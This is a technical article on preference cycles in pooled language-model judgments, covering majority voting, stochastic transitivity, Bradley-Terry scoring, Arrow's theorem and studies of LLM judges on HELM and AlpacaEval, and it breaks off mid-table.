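# Intransitivity in pooled language-model judgments and multi-agent voting

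## What a preference cycle is and where language-model verdicts are pooled

A preference cycle is a closed chain of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking fits such a chain, because some other option beats whichever one is ranked first. Voting theorists have long studied cycles, which now also matter in practice to people who build with language models. Developers use a model to decide which of two answers is better, and they often pool several verdicts by asking again with the answers swapped, averaging over many questions, putting several models on a panel, or letting a group of agents argue and then vote. Any of these steps can create a cycle that was not in the separate verdicts or remove one that was.

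The smallest example needs three judges and three answers. Judge 1 ranks the answers A, B, C. Judge 2 ranks them B, C, A, and judge 3 ranks them C, A, B. Now put each pair to a majority vote:

| Vote | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

A majority may have no consistent ranking even when every judge has one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections, though it is named after Condorcet, who formalised it later. A Condorcet cycle is a cycle in majority verdicts, and it can be of any length. Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that when one occurs, no overall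 ranking can agree with all the pairwise votes. If a winner is still needed, the result depends on the procedure. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and the winner of the first comparison faces the remaining option. C wins if the first comparison is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between A and C.

A *judge* is a language model asked to say which of two answers or options is better. Verdicts are *transitive* if, whenever they put A over B and B over C, they also put A over C. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes; the table has none. A *component* is one model, sample or role that gives a verdict, and the *composite* is the system that pools the verdicts into one output. In the table, the components are the three judges and the composite is the majority vote. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in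 *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, make the general point that pooled preferences may be intransitive even if every individual's preferences are transitive.

A cycle in a composite's output does not prove that pooling caused it, because the components may already have been cyclic. To attribute the cycle to pooling, one has to identify the components and check their judgments on the same items.

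### Four places where pooling happens

The most common kind of pooling involves a single model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), a judge model compares two models' answers to the same instruction. The researchers call the judge twice for each order of the answers and average the four results, so each component of the pool is one call. They swap the order because of *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Position bias alone can produce a cycle. If a judge always picks the first answer and is shown A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whatever the answers contain. Averaging over both orders gives three ties instead.

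Chawla and colleagues pool more widely within one model, across four wordings of the prompt, two orders, and several samples of each combination. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) get a choice probability from one query instead of repeated samples. They label the two options "1" and "2" and read the probability that the model assigns to each label as its first output token.

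Pooling over questions is a different operation, although the same study often does both. Xu and colleagues average a judge's preference between two models over all the instructions in their set to get a win rate for the pair. The component is now the judge's set of verdicts on one question. If the columns of the table stand for questions 1, 2 and 3, and A, B and C are the models that wrote the answers, the table shows one judge that is transitive on every question but has a cyclic overall record. This cycle may not be an error. Model A may really be better than B at most tasks, B better than C at most, and C better than A at most, because they are good at different things.

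Wasson and colleagues pool over orders and questions in one step. Their models judge which of two moral violations is worse, for seven moral principles, in six blocks of short scenarios and both orders, and the final analysis averages the twelve probabilities for each pair. From that average alone one can't tell whether a change came from mixing the orders or from mixing the scenarios. (They also test all twelve sets separately, which is what makes the study informative about components.)

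A *panel* is a set of different judges whose verdicts on the same item are pooled. Each component is one model, and the three-judge example applies directly. In practice, a panel member's verdict may itself be a composite, averaged over orders and samples.

In some systems, agents exchange messages before they vote. Each agent is a component, but its opinion may change during the discussion. Voting theory usually takes the ballots as given. If discussion makes the ballots more similar, a majority vote over them may be transitive when a vote over the initial opinions would have cycled. In that case, the discussion prevented the cycle, not the voting rule. A comparison between the group and its members therefore has to specify whether it uses ballots from before or after the discussion. The agents may also be the same model under different role instructions, in which case the roles are the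 components.

The pooling rule matters in all four places. Suppose three components prefer A to B with probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. A wins two to one if the rule counts verdicts, but loses if it averages the probabilities, because the average is 0.40. Since the rule can change which option wins a pair, the same verdicts can contain a cycle under one rule and none under the other.

### Counting cycles

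*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that a set of verdicts, with one for every pair of options and no ties, is transitive exactly when it contains no 3-cycle. It is therefore enough to check triples, because any longer cycle implies a 3-cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and the cycle continues from C through other options back to A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a 3-cycle. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a shorter cycle, and the same step can be repeated until a 3-cycle is found.

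Nobody has to inspect the triples one by one, either. In a transitive triple exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins is therefore on top in s(s−1)/2 triples, and whatever remains must be cyclic:

number of 3-cycles = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − the sum of s(s−1)/2 over all n options

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to models that rank people for housing help or emergency care. Dividing the number of 3-cycles by the number of triples gives the share of triples that cycle. Dividing it instead by the largest possible number of 3-cycles, and subtracting the result from 1, gives Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, where 1 means no cycles and 0 means as many as possible.

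The share of triples that are cyclic can't get anywhere near 100 percent on a long list. With seven options, at most 14 of the 35 triples can be cyclic, and the maximum share falls towards one quarter as the list grows. Coin flips also give one quarter on average, since two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles. A judge with 24 percent cyclic triples on a long list is therefore roughly as inconsistent as a judge can be, and calling it "76 percent consistent" would be misleading.

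Another common measure is the share of items with at least one cycle, where an item is a whole set of options. Wasson and colleagues use this measure on sets of seven options, each with 21 pairs and 35 triples, and count a set as cyclic if any of its triples is cyclic. The two measures can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a judge compares the options in ten such sets, and each set contains exactly one 3-cycle. A single verdict per set can cause this, if the third-placed option beats the first in an otherwise consistent ranking. Only 10 of the 350 triples are then cyclic, or 2.9 percent, but 100 percent of the sets contain a cycle.

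A second judge could have nine sets with no cycles and one with the maximum of 14. Then 4 percent of its triples are cyclic and 10 percent of its sets contain a cycle, so it does worse than the first judge on triples and far better on sets. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader about at least one of the judges.

The gap also depends on the size of the sets. With three options there is only one triple, so the measures coincide. With seven, if 2 percent of triples cycled independently of each other, about half of all sets would contain a cycle. This is only a rough guide, because triples share pairs and so aren't independent. Comparing such rates across studies with different numbers of options is therefore a bad idea.

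Ties can also make reported rates of non-transitivity misleading. Xu and colleagues report the percentage of instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models are non-transitive, and they include patterns such as A over B, B over C, and a tie between A and C. They treat any probability from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker of their two judges, this rule raises the rate from under 2 percent to above 20 percent.

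These measures also don't show whether a judge would give the same ranking if it were run again. Pokharel and colleagues describe an extreme case, a method that draws a random ranking on each run and reports every comparison to match it. The comparisons within each run are perfectly transitive, but the rankings are worthless because they are random.

### When the verdicts are probabilities

Sampled verdicts vary, so researchers often work with the probability that a judge picks A over B. There are several versions of transitivity for probabilities, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, compares them. They all assume that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

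If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, *weak stochastic transitivity* requires that A also beat C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires the probability that A beats C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. An intermediate form, moderate stochastic transitivity, requires it to be greater than the smaller of the two, unless all three probabilities are equal.

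Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.7. If A beats C with probability 0.85, all the conditions hold. At 0.75, the strong form fails. At 0.6, only the weak form holds, and at 0.4, none of them holds. Only the last case is a cycle, because C beats A more often than not. At 0.75 and 0.6, the ranking A, B, C still agrees with every majority.

Chawla and colleagues measure how far the third probability falls short of the strong requirement (0.05 in the 0.75 case) and average the shortfall over triples, after ordering each triple by average win rate. This statistic suits their purpose of testing whether noise around a single set of scores could explain a model's choices, but it can be well above zero in data with no cycles. The weak form treats a preference of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99, so Wasson and colleagues add a stricter test, in which every pair must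 agree with a single ranking at probability 0.9 or more.

Even a failure of the weak form leaves room for transitive components. Imagine that each time a question arrives, one of the three judges from the table, picked at random, answers it. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability only 1/3. The weak form fails although a consistent ranking stands behind every answer. Wasson and colleagues give a similar case, with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and state a condition that any mixture of rankings must meet for every three options:

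P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For up to five options, if the pooled probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options, some mixture of rankings can produce them. The three judges satisfy it exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, but they violate weak stochastic transitivity. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 1/2 violate the inequality but satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so neither test implies the other. If the pooled probabilities violate the inequality, at least some components were not transitive rankers, or the mix of components changed from one pair to the next. If they satisfy it, the components could all be transitive, but the test doesn't prove that they are.

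### The Bradley-Terry model

Many pipelines end by turning the pairwise results into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option i one score u(i) and derives every win probability from the difference of two scores:

P(i beats j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j))))

In the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), explains that these probabilities always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and always produce a single ranking. It also explains that the model can't fit rock-paper-scissors cycles, because it has only n−1 free parameters to describe n(n−1)/2 pairs. With twenty options, that is 19 parameters for 190 pairs.

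Each answer in the table has three wins in six comparisons, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, and the cycle becomes a three-way tie. If the margins are uneven, the fit can instead produce a ranking that contradicts some of the majorities. Suppose A beats B in 90 percent of comparisons, B beats C in 60 percent and C beats A in 60 percent. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted ranking follows total wins and puts A first, C second and B last, which contradicts the majorities for B over C and for C over A. A Bradley-Terry fit always produces a transitive ranking, so the ranking is no evidence that the verdicts behind it were transitive. For this reason, Ma and colleagues look for a set of winners instead of a single ranking.

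Given two of the win rates in a triple, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the third, and Xu and colleagues measure how far a judge's preferences lie from these predictions. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each, the formula predicts about 0.84 for A over C. An observed 0.7 would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but still count as a deviation. Their tie rule can classify a judge's preferences as non-transitive even when they follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. If such a judge gave 0.52 for A over B and 0.52 for B over C, it would give 0.54 for A over C. The rule counts this as two ties and a win, which is on their list of non-transitive patterns.

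## When voting creates cycles and when it removes them

Transitive judges produce a cyclic majority only when they disagree in fairly unusual ways. One way to gauge how unusual is to assume that the judges have no common leaning and each picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Voting theorists call this assumption *impartial culture*.

Three options allow six rankings, so three judges can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A majority cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A needs at least two votes for each link, or six in total. A transitive judge can agree with at most two of the links, so three judges can supply at most six votes. To reach six, each judge must reject exactly one link, and no two judges can reject the same one. This happens only when the judges hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the judges,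 and the cycle in the opposite direction adds another six, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 1 in 18 (5.6 percent).

Larger panels cycle somewhat more often, up to a limit. In a random ranking, a judge who prefers A to B has only a one-in-three chance of also preferring B to C, so the three vote margins around the loop have a correlation of −1/3 with each other. With many judges the margins follow a normal distribution, and the chance that all three point the same way round is

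2 × [1/8 + (3/(4π)) × arcsin(−1/3)] ≈ 0.088

Requiring every judge to be transitive lowers the rate of cycles from 25 percent, the rate for coin flips, to about 8.8 percent. Adding more judges does not lower it further if they all rank at random.

Longer lists of options make cycles much more likely. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three voters rank options at random, the majority preference is transitive in 94.4 percent of cases with three options, 67.6 percent with five and 14.2 percent with nine. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when three or more people rank n answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

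Splitting the options into separate triples shows where the exponential comes from. Thirty options make ten such triples. With random rankings the triples are independent, so the probability that three judges produce no cycle within any of them is (17/18)¹⁰, or about 56 percent. With three hundred options and a hundred triples, it is 0.3 percent. The chance of avoiding every cycle is far smaller, because options from different triples can also form cycles.

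Judges usually share some leaning, and Liu and colleagues extend the bound to the Luce model, which allows for this. Each option has a positive weight, and a judge fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining options with probability proportional to their weights. The exponential bound still holds if the weights stay between fixed limits, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of judges, so it is not very informative for a short list with a clear favourite. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, three judges produce a cycle only 2.5 percent of the time. The chance falls to zero as the panel grows, because each judge prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3 and A to C with probability 4/5, so a large panel will almost certainly have a majority for each of these preferences.

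A cycle among some answers may not affect which answer comes first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one answer beats three others with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the votes, while those three form a cycle. If judges rank n answers at random, the chance that one answer beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) falls roughly as 1/√n for three judges and nearly as 1/n for large panels. The chance of having no cycles falls much faster, at an exponential rate, so cycles are less of a problem for a system that needs only the best answer than for one that needs a full ranking.

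### Any pattern of wins is possible

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting among transitive voters can produce every possible pattern of pairwise wins. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) explains his construction, which adds two voters for each pair of options. To make A beat B, one voter ranks A first, B second and the remaining options after them in some order. The other ranks the remaining options in the reverse order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B but disagree about every other pair, so they add two votes to A's margin over B and leave the other margins unchanged. Repeating this for every pair, with the desired winner in A's place, produces the whole pattern.

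The method needs n(n−1) judges, or ninety for ten options. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) studies the more limited range of patterns that small panels can produce. Three transitive judges can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows that five judges can produce every pattern on up to twelve options, but not every pattern on twenty-two. If a panel of three compares seven answers and reports only the winner of each pair, nobody can tell from the report whether the judges were transitive.

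Three transitive judges can produce a 3-cycle only if all three votes are 2 to 1, by the argument that gave 1 in 18. A unanimous vote within a three-judge panel's 3-cycle therefore proves that at least one judge was cyclic. In a panel of any size, if every judge is transitive, the votes for the three links add up to at most twice the number of judges. This is the triangle inequality for mixtures of rankings, written in votes instead of probabilities. An outsider can check this limit from published tallies without seeing any individual ballot.

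### The order of the votes decides the winner

Many selection procedures don't compare every pair of answers. They keep a current best answer, compare it with the next one, and carry the winner forward. In a 3-cycle, the answer that enters last always wins because the first vote has eliminated the only answer that could beat it, so whoever sets the order chooses the result.

With four options, the procedure can even select one that every judge ranks below another available option. For example, three judges might rank the options ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, from best to worst. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins 2 to 1. A then beats B 2 to 1, and D beats A 2 to 1. The procedure selects D, although all three judges prefer C.

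A Condorcet winner prevents this because it wins whenever it enters and stays in place afterwards, even if other options form a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem and the cost of other rules

Switching to another voting rule removes the cycle, but the new rule must violate some other modest condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions that Kenneth Arrow placed on rules for turning individual rankings into a collective one. The rule must accept every combination of rankings and always return a ranking, possibly with ties. If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must do so too. No single voter may dictate the result. The collective order of two options may depend only on how the voters order those two. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are at least two voters and three options.

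Pairwise majority can fail to return a ranking. Averaging each option's rank across voters always returns one, but the order of two options can then depend on a third. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM, a benchmark suite that reports accuracy, running time, output length and other metrics for language models. They ranked fifteen models by average rank on those three metrics, using the high-school world history questions, and Claude 3 Opus came out above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2 to the list put GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's measurements had changed. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed some pair in this way. A Bradley-Terry ranking based on total wins can change in a similar way, since total wins depend on which other models are in the list.

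In Arrow's framework, voters supply only rankings, but language models can also give grades. If several judges grade each answer separately and their grades are averaged, every answer gets a single number. The resulting order can't cycle, and adding another answer doesn't change the existing numbers. Averaging assumes, however, that a grade of 7 means the same from one judge as from another. Arrow thought such comparisons between people made no sense, and anyone who averages grades from different models has to justify making them.

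### When disagreement is harmless

Judges can disagree about which option is best and still have a transitive majority. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black gave a condition that guarantees this when the options are arranged on a line, such as budgets from small to large. A judge's preferences are *single-peaked* if the judge has a favourite position and, on each side of it, prefers options nearer to it. If all judges have single-peaked preferences along the same line, there are no Condorcet cycles. With an odd number of judges there are no ties either, and, as Conitzer notes, the winner is the median of the judges' favourites.

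With three options, left, middle and right, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle option last. Anyone who prefers left to middle must then rank the options left, middle, right, and so also prefers left to right. So if a majority prefers left to middle, a majority also prefers left to right, which rules out the cycle where left beats middle, middle beats right and right beats left. The same argument with left and right swapped rules out the opposite cycle.

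In the three-judge example, each option comes last on one ballot, so whichever option goes in the middle, one judge ranks it last. Therefore no ordering of the options makes all three rankings single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) also points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

The condition is demanding because all the judges must place the options along the same line. Conitzer points out that cycles can return when the options differ in two dimensions, as when a candidate is left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones. Answers to an open-ended question differ in accuracy, length, tone and more, so there is no general reason to expect a single line. Majorities are also transitive when voters nearly agree. Gordienko and colleagues prove this for the case where no two voters disagree about more than one pair of options. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many panels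 that violate them will still produce a ranking.

### A benchmark in which metrics vote

Gordienko and colleagues tested these ideas on real data by treating metrics as voters and language models as the options. They used HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A metric gives every model a number, so no metric can be cyclic by itself, and any cycle in the majority comes from pooling. On formal logic they found the three-judge example almost to the letter:

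| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

By two metrics to one, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but their search made it easy to find at least one. For each subject, they tried all 20 groups of three metrics out of six and counted the subject as cyclic if any group produced a cycle among any three models. The 22 models form 1,540 sets of three, so each subject offers about 30,800 opportunities for a cycle. At the random rate of 1 in 18, one would expect about 1,700 cycles per subject. Finding a cycle in nearly every subject therefore does not show that a typical comparison is cyclic.

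In their main experiment, which covered 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, the majority was transitive in 93.7 percent of cases, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings of the same sizes. With three accuracy metrics, the majority was always transitive. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric (time or length), it was transitive in 99.94 percent of cases, and with one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, in 80.8 percent. Cycles are more common when the metrics trade off against each other, as accuracy, speed and brevity do, than when they measure nearly the same thing and so rank the models in nearly the same way.

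Rankings with different top choices don't always produce a cycle. On the human-ageing questions, one version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, another on length, and GPT-3.5 on time. But the three rankings were single-peaked, so majority voting produced no cycle and put the version with the shortest output first. Whether a cycle forms depends on the full rankings, including which option comes last.

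Measurement noise also affected whether the majority was transitive. Gordienko and colleagues took the cases with a transitive majority on accuracy, time and length, resampled the exam questions with replacement, and recalculated all three metrics. On average, the majority was no longer transitive in 5.6 percent of these resamples. A cycle found with one set of questions may therefore not occur with another.

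### When pooling removes cycles

Transitive voters have no cycles in their individual verdicts, so pooling those verdicts can create cycles but has none to remove. Judges that make mistakes have cycles of their own, which a majority vote can remove.

Let there be one true order, A above B above C. A judge compares each pair separately and gets it right with probability p, and a mistake on one pair has no effect on the others. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The judge says A over B, B over C and C over A by getting the first two pairs right and the last one wrong, which has probability p²(1−p). The opposite cycle requires mistakes on A–B and B–C and a correct verdict on A–C, with probability p(1−p)². Together:

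p²(1−p) + p(1−p)² = p(1−p)[p + (1−p)] = p(1−p)

At p = 0.7 the triple is cyclic 21 percent of the time. If three such judges vote on each pair and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p) = 0.784, and the same formula gives a cycle rate of 0.784 × 0.216, or about 17 percent. A majority of nine is right with probability 0.901, so about 9 percent of triples are cyclic. With twenty-five judges the rate drops below 2 percent. The rate falls because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, the accuracy of the majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided they are independently right more than half the time.

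Fewer cycles don't imply better verdicts. The formula gives the same value for p and 1−p, so judges who are right only 30 percent of the time also go from 21 percent cyclic triples to 9 percent when nine of them vote, as their majority moves toward the reverse of the true order.

The model ignores ties and treats every pair as equally difficult. Real judges would probably find A against C easier than A against B or B against C, which strengthens the result. If judges are right 90 percent of the time on A against C and 70 percent of the time on the other two pairs, a single judge produces a cycle 13 percent of the time, while a majority vote of nine judges produces one only 1 percent of the time. The model also assumes that a judge's mistakes on different pairs are unrelated. A judge that forms a hidden score for each answer and compares the scores can make many mistakes without ever producing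 a cycle, in which case voting has no cycles to remove.

Independence between judges matters most. Nine identical judges always agree, so the majority gives the same verdicts as a single judge and 21 percent of triples remain cyclic. Partial copying gives a rate between those for identical and independent judges. Suppose that for each pair a coin flip decides whether all nine judges share one verdict or err independently. The majority is then right 80 percent of the time, and 16 percent of triples are cyclic. Even an unlimited number of such judges couldn't bring the rate below about 13 percent, because voting doesn't cancel mistakes that all the judges share.

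### Opposed criteria or independent errors

Independent judges can also make things worse. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time on A–B and on B–C, but only 40 percent of the time on A–C, perhaps because C has some superficially attractive feature that stands out only beside A. The most likely verdicts on the three pairs now form a cycle. One judge produces a cyclic triple 33 percent of the time, and a majority of nine does so 60 percent of the time, since voting makes the majority more faithful to a pattern that is itself cyclic. The rates for three options are:

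| Judges | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, right 70% of the time on every pair | 21% | 17% | 9% |
| Identical judges, right 70% of the time on every pair | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Independent errors, right 70%, 70% and 40% of the time | 33% | 41% | 60% |
| Transitive judges with random rankings | 0% | 5.6% | 7.8% |

As more independent judges join, the majority on each pair settles on the verdict that a randomly drawn judge is more likely to give. If these favoured verdicts fit one ranking, any cycles come from noise, and a large enough panel removes them. If the favoured verdicts form a cycle, a large panel produces it almost every time. Opposed criteria can create such a cycle even when each judge's verdicts are transitive. For example, one third of the judges may care most about accuracy, one third about speed and one third about brevity,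 with the rankings from the formal-logic table.

Asking each judge the same question again can partly distinguish random errors from differences in standards. Random errors change from one run to the next, while a judge applying a different standard will keep giving the same dissenting verdict. Repetition can't reveal a mistake that every judge shares, because that mistake is also stable across runs and produces no dissent.

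## Cycles in one judge's verdicts and what averaging over questions does to them

AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard for language models, relies on transitivity to save money. Each model answers the same fixed set of instructions, a judge compares its answers with those of one baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the leaderboard ranks the models by how often they win. If A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with the baseline and B wins 50 percent, A ranks above B, although the judge never compares their answers directly.

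Xu and colleagues compared models directly with one another, using 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo served as judges. A judge reads two answers labelled "m" and "M", and its preference is the probability it assigns to each label, averaged over both orders of the answers. OpenAI released both judges in 2023, and the work was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, so the rates it reports are a poor guide to current judges. The study is still useful because it follows one set of verdicts from single questions to a complete ranking.

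### Cycles on single questions

The researchers first picked four groups of three models, from clearly unequal to closely matched, and counted the instructions on which each judge's preferences were not transitive:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, near-ties count as ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, near-ties count as ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clear gaps | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
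| A clear gap, then a close pair | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close pair, then a clear gap | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Two close pairs | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The main intransitivity rates, about 4 to 8 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, depend on counting near-even preferences as ties. Without that rule, between 2 and 23 cases remain per 805 instructions, and nearly all of them are true cycles because exact ties are rare.

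Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is more non-transitive. Their measure of distance from the Bradley-Terry predictions supports this, since it is about twice as high for that judge. But both judges average 1.3 percent true cycles, so the large gap in their overall non-transitivity rates comes from near-ties.

Position bias produces most of these near-ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo often picks an answer because of its position, and averaging over the two orders gives a preference close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, determine which side of 0.5 the average falls on. A judge that always slightly favors the longer answer would rank answers by length and never produce a cycle, so the low rate of true cycles is not evidence of good judgment.

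### Position bias and answers of similar quality

To separate position bias from other causes, the researchers looked for instructions on which the judge kept the same preference in all three pairs after they swapped the order of the answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, fewer than 4 percent of instructions passed. With GPT-4-Turbo and the most closely matched models, 217 of the 805 passed, and only one of those was non-transitive. Without the tie rule, 22 of the other 588 instructions (3.7 percent) were non-transitive.

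Xu and colleagues infer from the cycles that survive this check that position bias isn't the only cause. They suggest that when answers are of similar quality, the judge's own criteria may lead it to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. That may be right, but one instruction out of 217 is weak evidence for it.

Across all 1,140 possible groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations were most common where all three had similar win rates on the leaderboard. They also became more common as the effect of swapping the order of the answers grew. These two causes are hard to separate, because a judge's verdict usually flips more easily when the answers are close in quality.

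Averaging both orders, rather than showing each pair once in a random order, cut violations by 17 to 44 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, with the smallest reduction for the closely matched models. It slightly increased violations for GPT-3.5-Turbo because so many of the averages counted as ties.

The researchers also tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the closely matched models. Some included a checklist of yes/no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for the instruction. Others asked for reasoning before the verdict, and two allowed the judge to declare a tie.

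| Prompt | Instructions with no flips after swapping | Non-transitive, no tie rule | Non-transitive, near-ties count as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 23 | 68 |
| Verdict with checklist | 227 | 23 | 64 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 47 | 153 |
| Reasoning with checklist | 268 | 52 | 177 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 92 | 144 |
| Reasoning with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 139 | 193 |

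Asking for reasoning made the verdicts less sensitive to order but doubled the number of violations. Choosing a prompt because it reduces position bias could therefore lead to more cycles. Xu and colleagues guess that reasoning brings out criteria that conflict with each other or with the checklist, but they didn't test this. The last two rows probably overstate the number of true cycles, because a declared tie can also break transitivity.

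### Averaging over 805 questions

The researchers found cycles on single questions, but they found none among the 20 models after averaging each pair's preferences over all the questions.

They suggest that cyclic questions were too rare to affect the averages. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the averages can form a cycle even when no individual question does. The models' strengths must also have been similar enough from one question to the next for the average results to fit one ranking.

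A cycle did appear when the researchers kept only one of the four calls for each comparison, chosen at random. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle is probably noise, because the three models were almost tied. Their scores in the full tournament imply win probabilities between 0.50 and 0.52 for all three pairs. In the closely matched group, GPT-4-Turbo flipped about 40 percent of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, so keeping one random call can easily move a win rate by a percentage point, which is enough to reverse some of these results.

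Xu and colleagues also report a milder "soft" non-transitivity in the averages. GPT-4-Turbo wins 50 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o wins 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 50 percent win rate means equal scores, so GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it wins 72 percent.

They call this a subtle violation of transitivity, but 72 percent satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the third figure be at least 68 percent. The example departs from the Bradley-Terry formula without breaking any of the usual forms of transitivity. The departure is also small, given that each win rate is measured on 805 questions and has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

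Averaging can cause such a departure even if the judge follows the formula perfectly on each question. Here is an example with two questions:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Question 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Each question fits Bradley-Terry apart from rounding, but the averages don't. Bradley-Terry predicts 0.54 for A over C, and the average is 0.70. Swapping the names A and B makes the averages 0.50 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C, which also violate strong stochastic transitivity. Soft non-transitivity between models therefore doesn't prove that the judge was inconsistent on any question.

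### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Changing the baseline gives better evidence that strong stochastic transitivity fails. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models twenty times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four models held the same position in every ranking. On average, 61 percent of the models kept their position from one ranking to another.

If strong stochastic transitivity held for every triple, every baseline would give the same order apart from ties, because a model that beats another would do at least as well against any third model as the other does. So some triples must violate it, even though none is a cycle. Suppose A beats B 52 percent of the time, A beats C 65 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time. All three majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C. A ranks above B when B is the baseline, but B ranks above A when C is the baseline.

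The reported instability may be less serious than it sounds, because several of the 20 models are nearly tied. Small errors can change their order, and one model that moves up several places pushes others down.

To avoid depending on a baseline, the researchers held a *round-robin tournament*, in which every model meets every other, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. They counted preferences instead of whole wins, so a preference of 0.7 added 0.7 of a win to one model and 0.3 to the other. They then compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. Its Kendall correlations with the Arena ranking imply the following numbers of pairs, out of 190, in a different order:

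| | Fixed baseline | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
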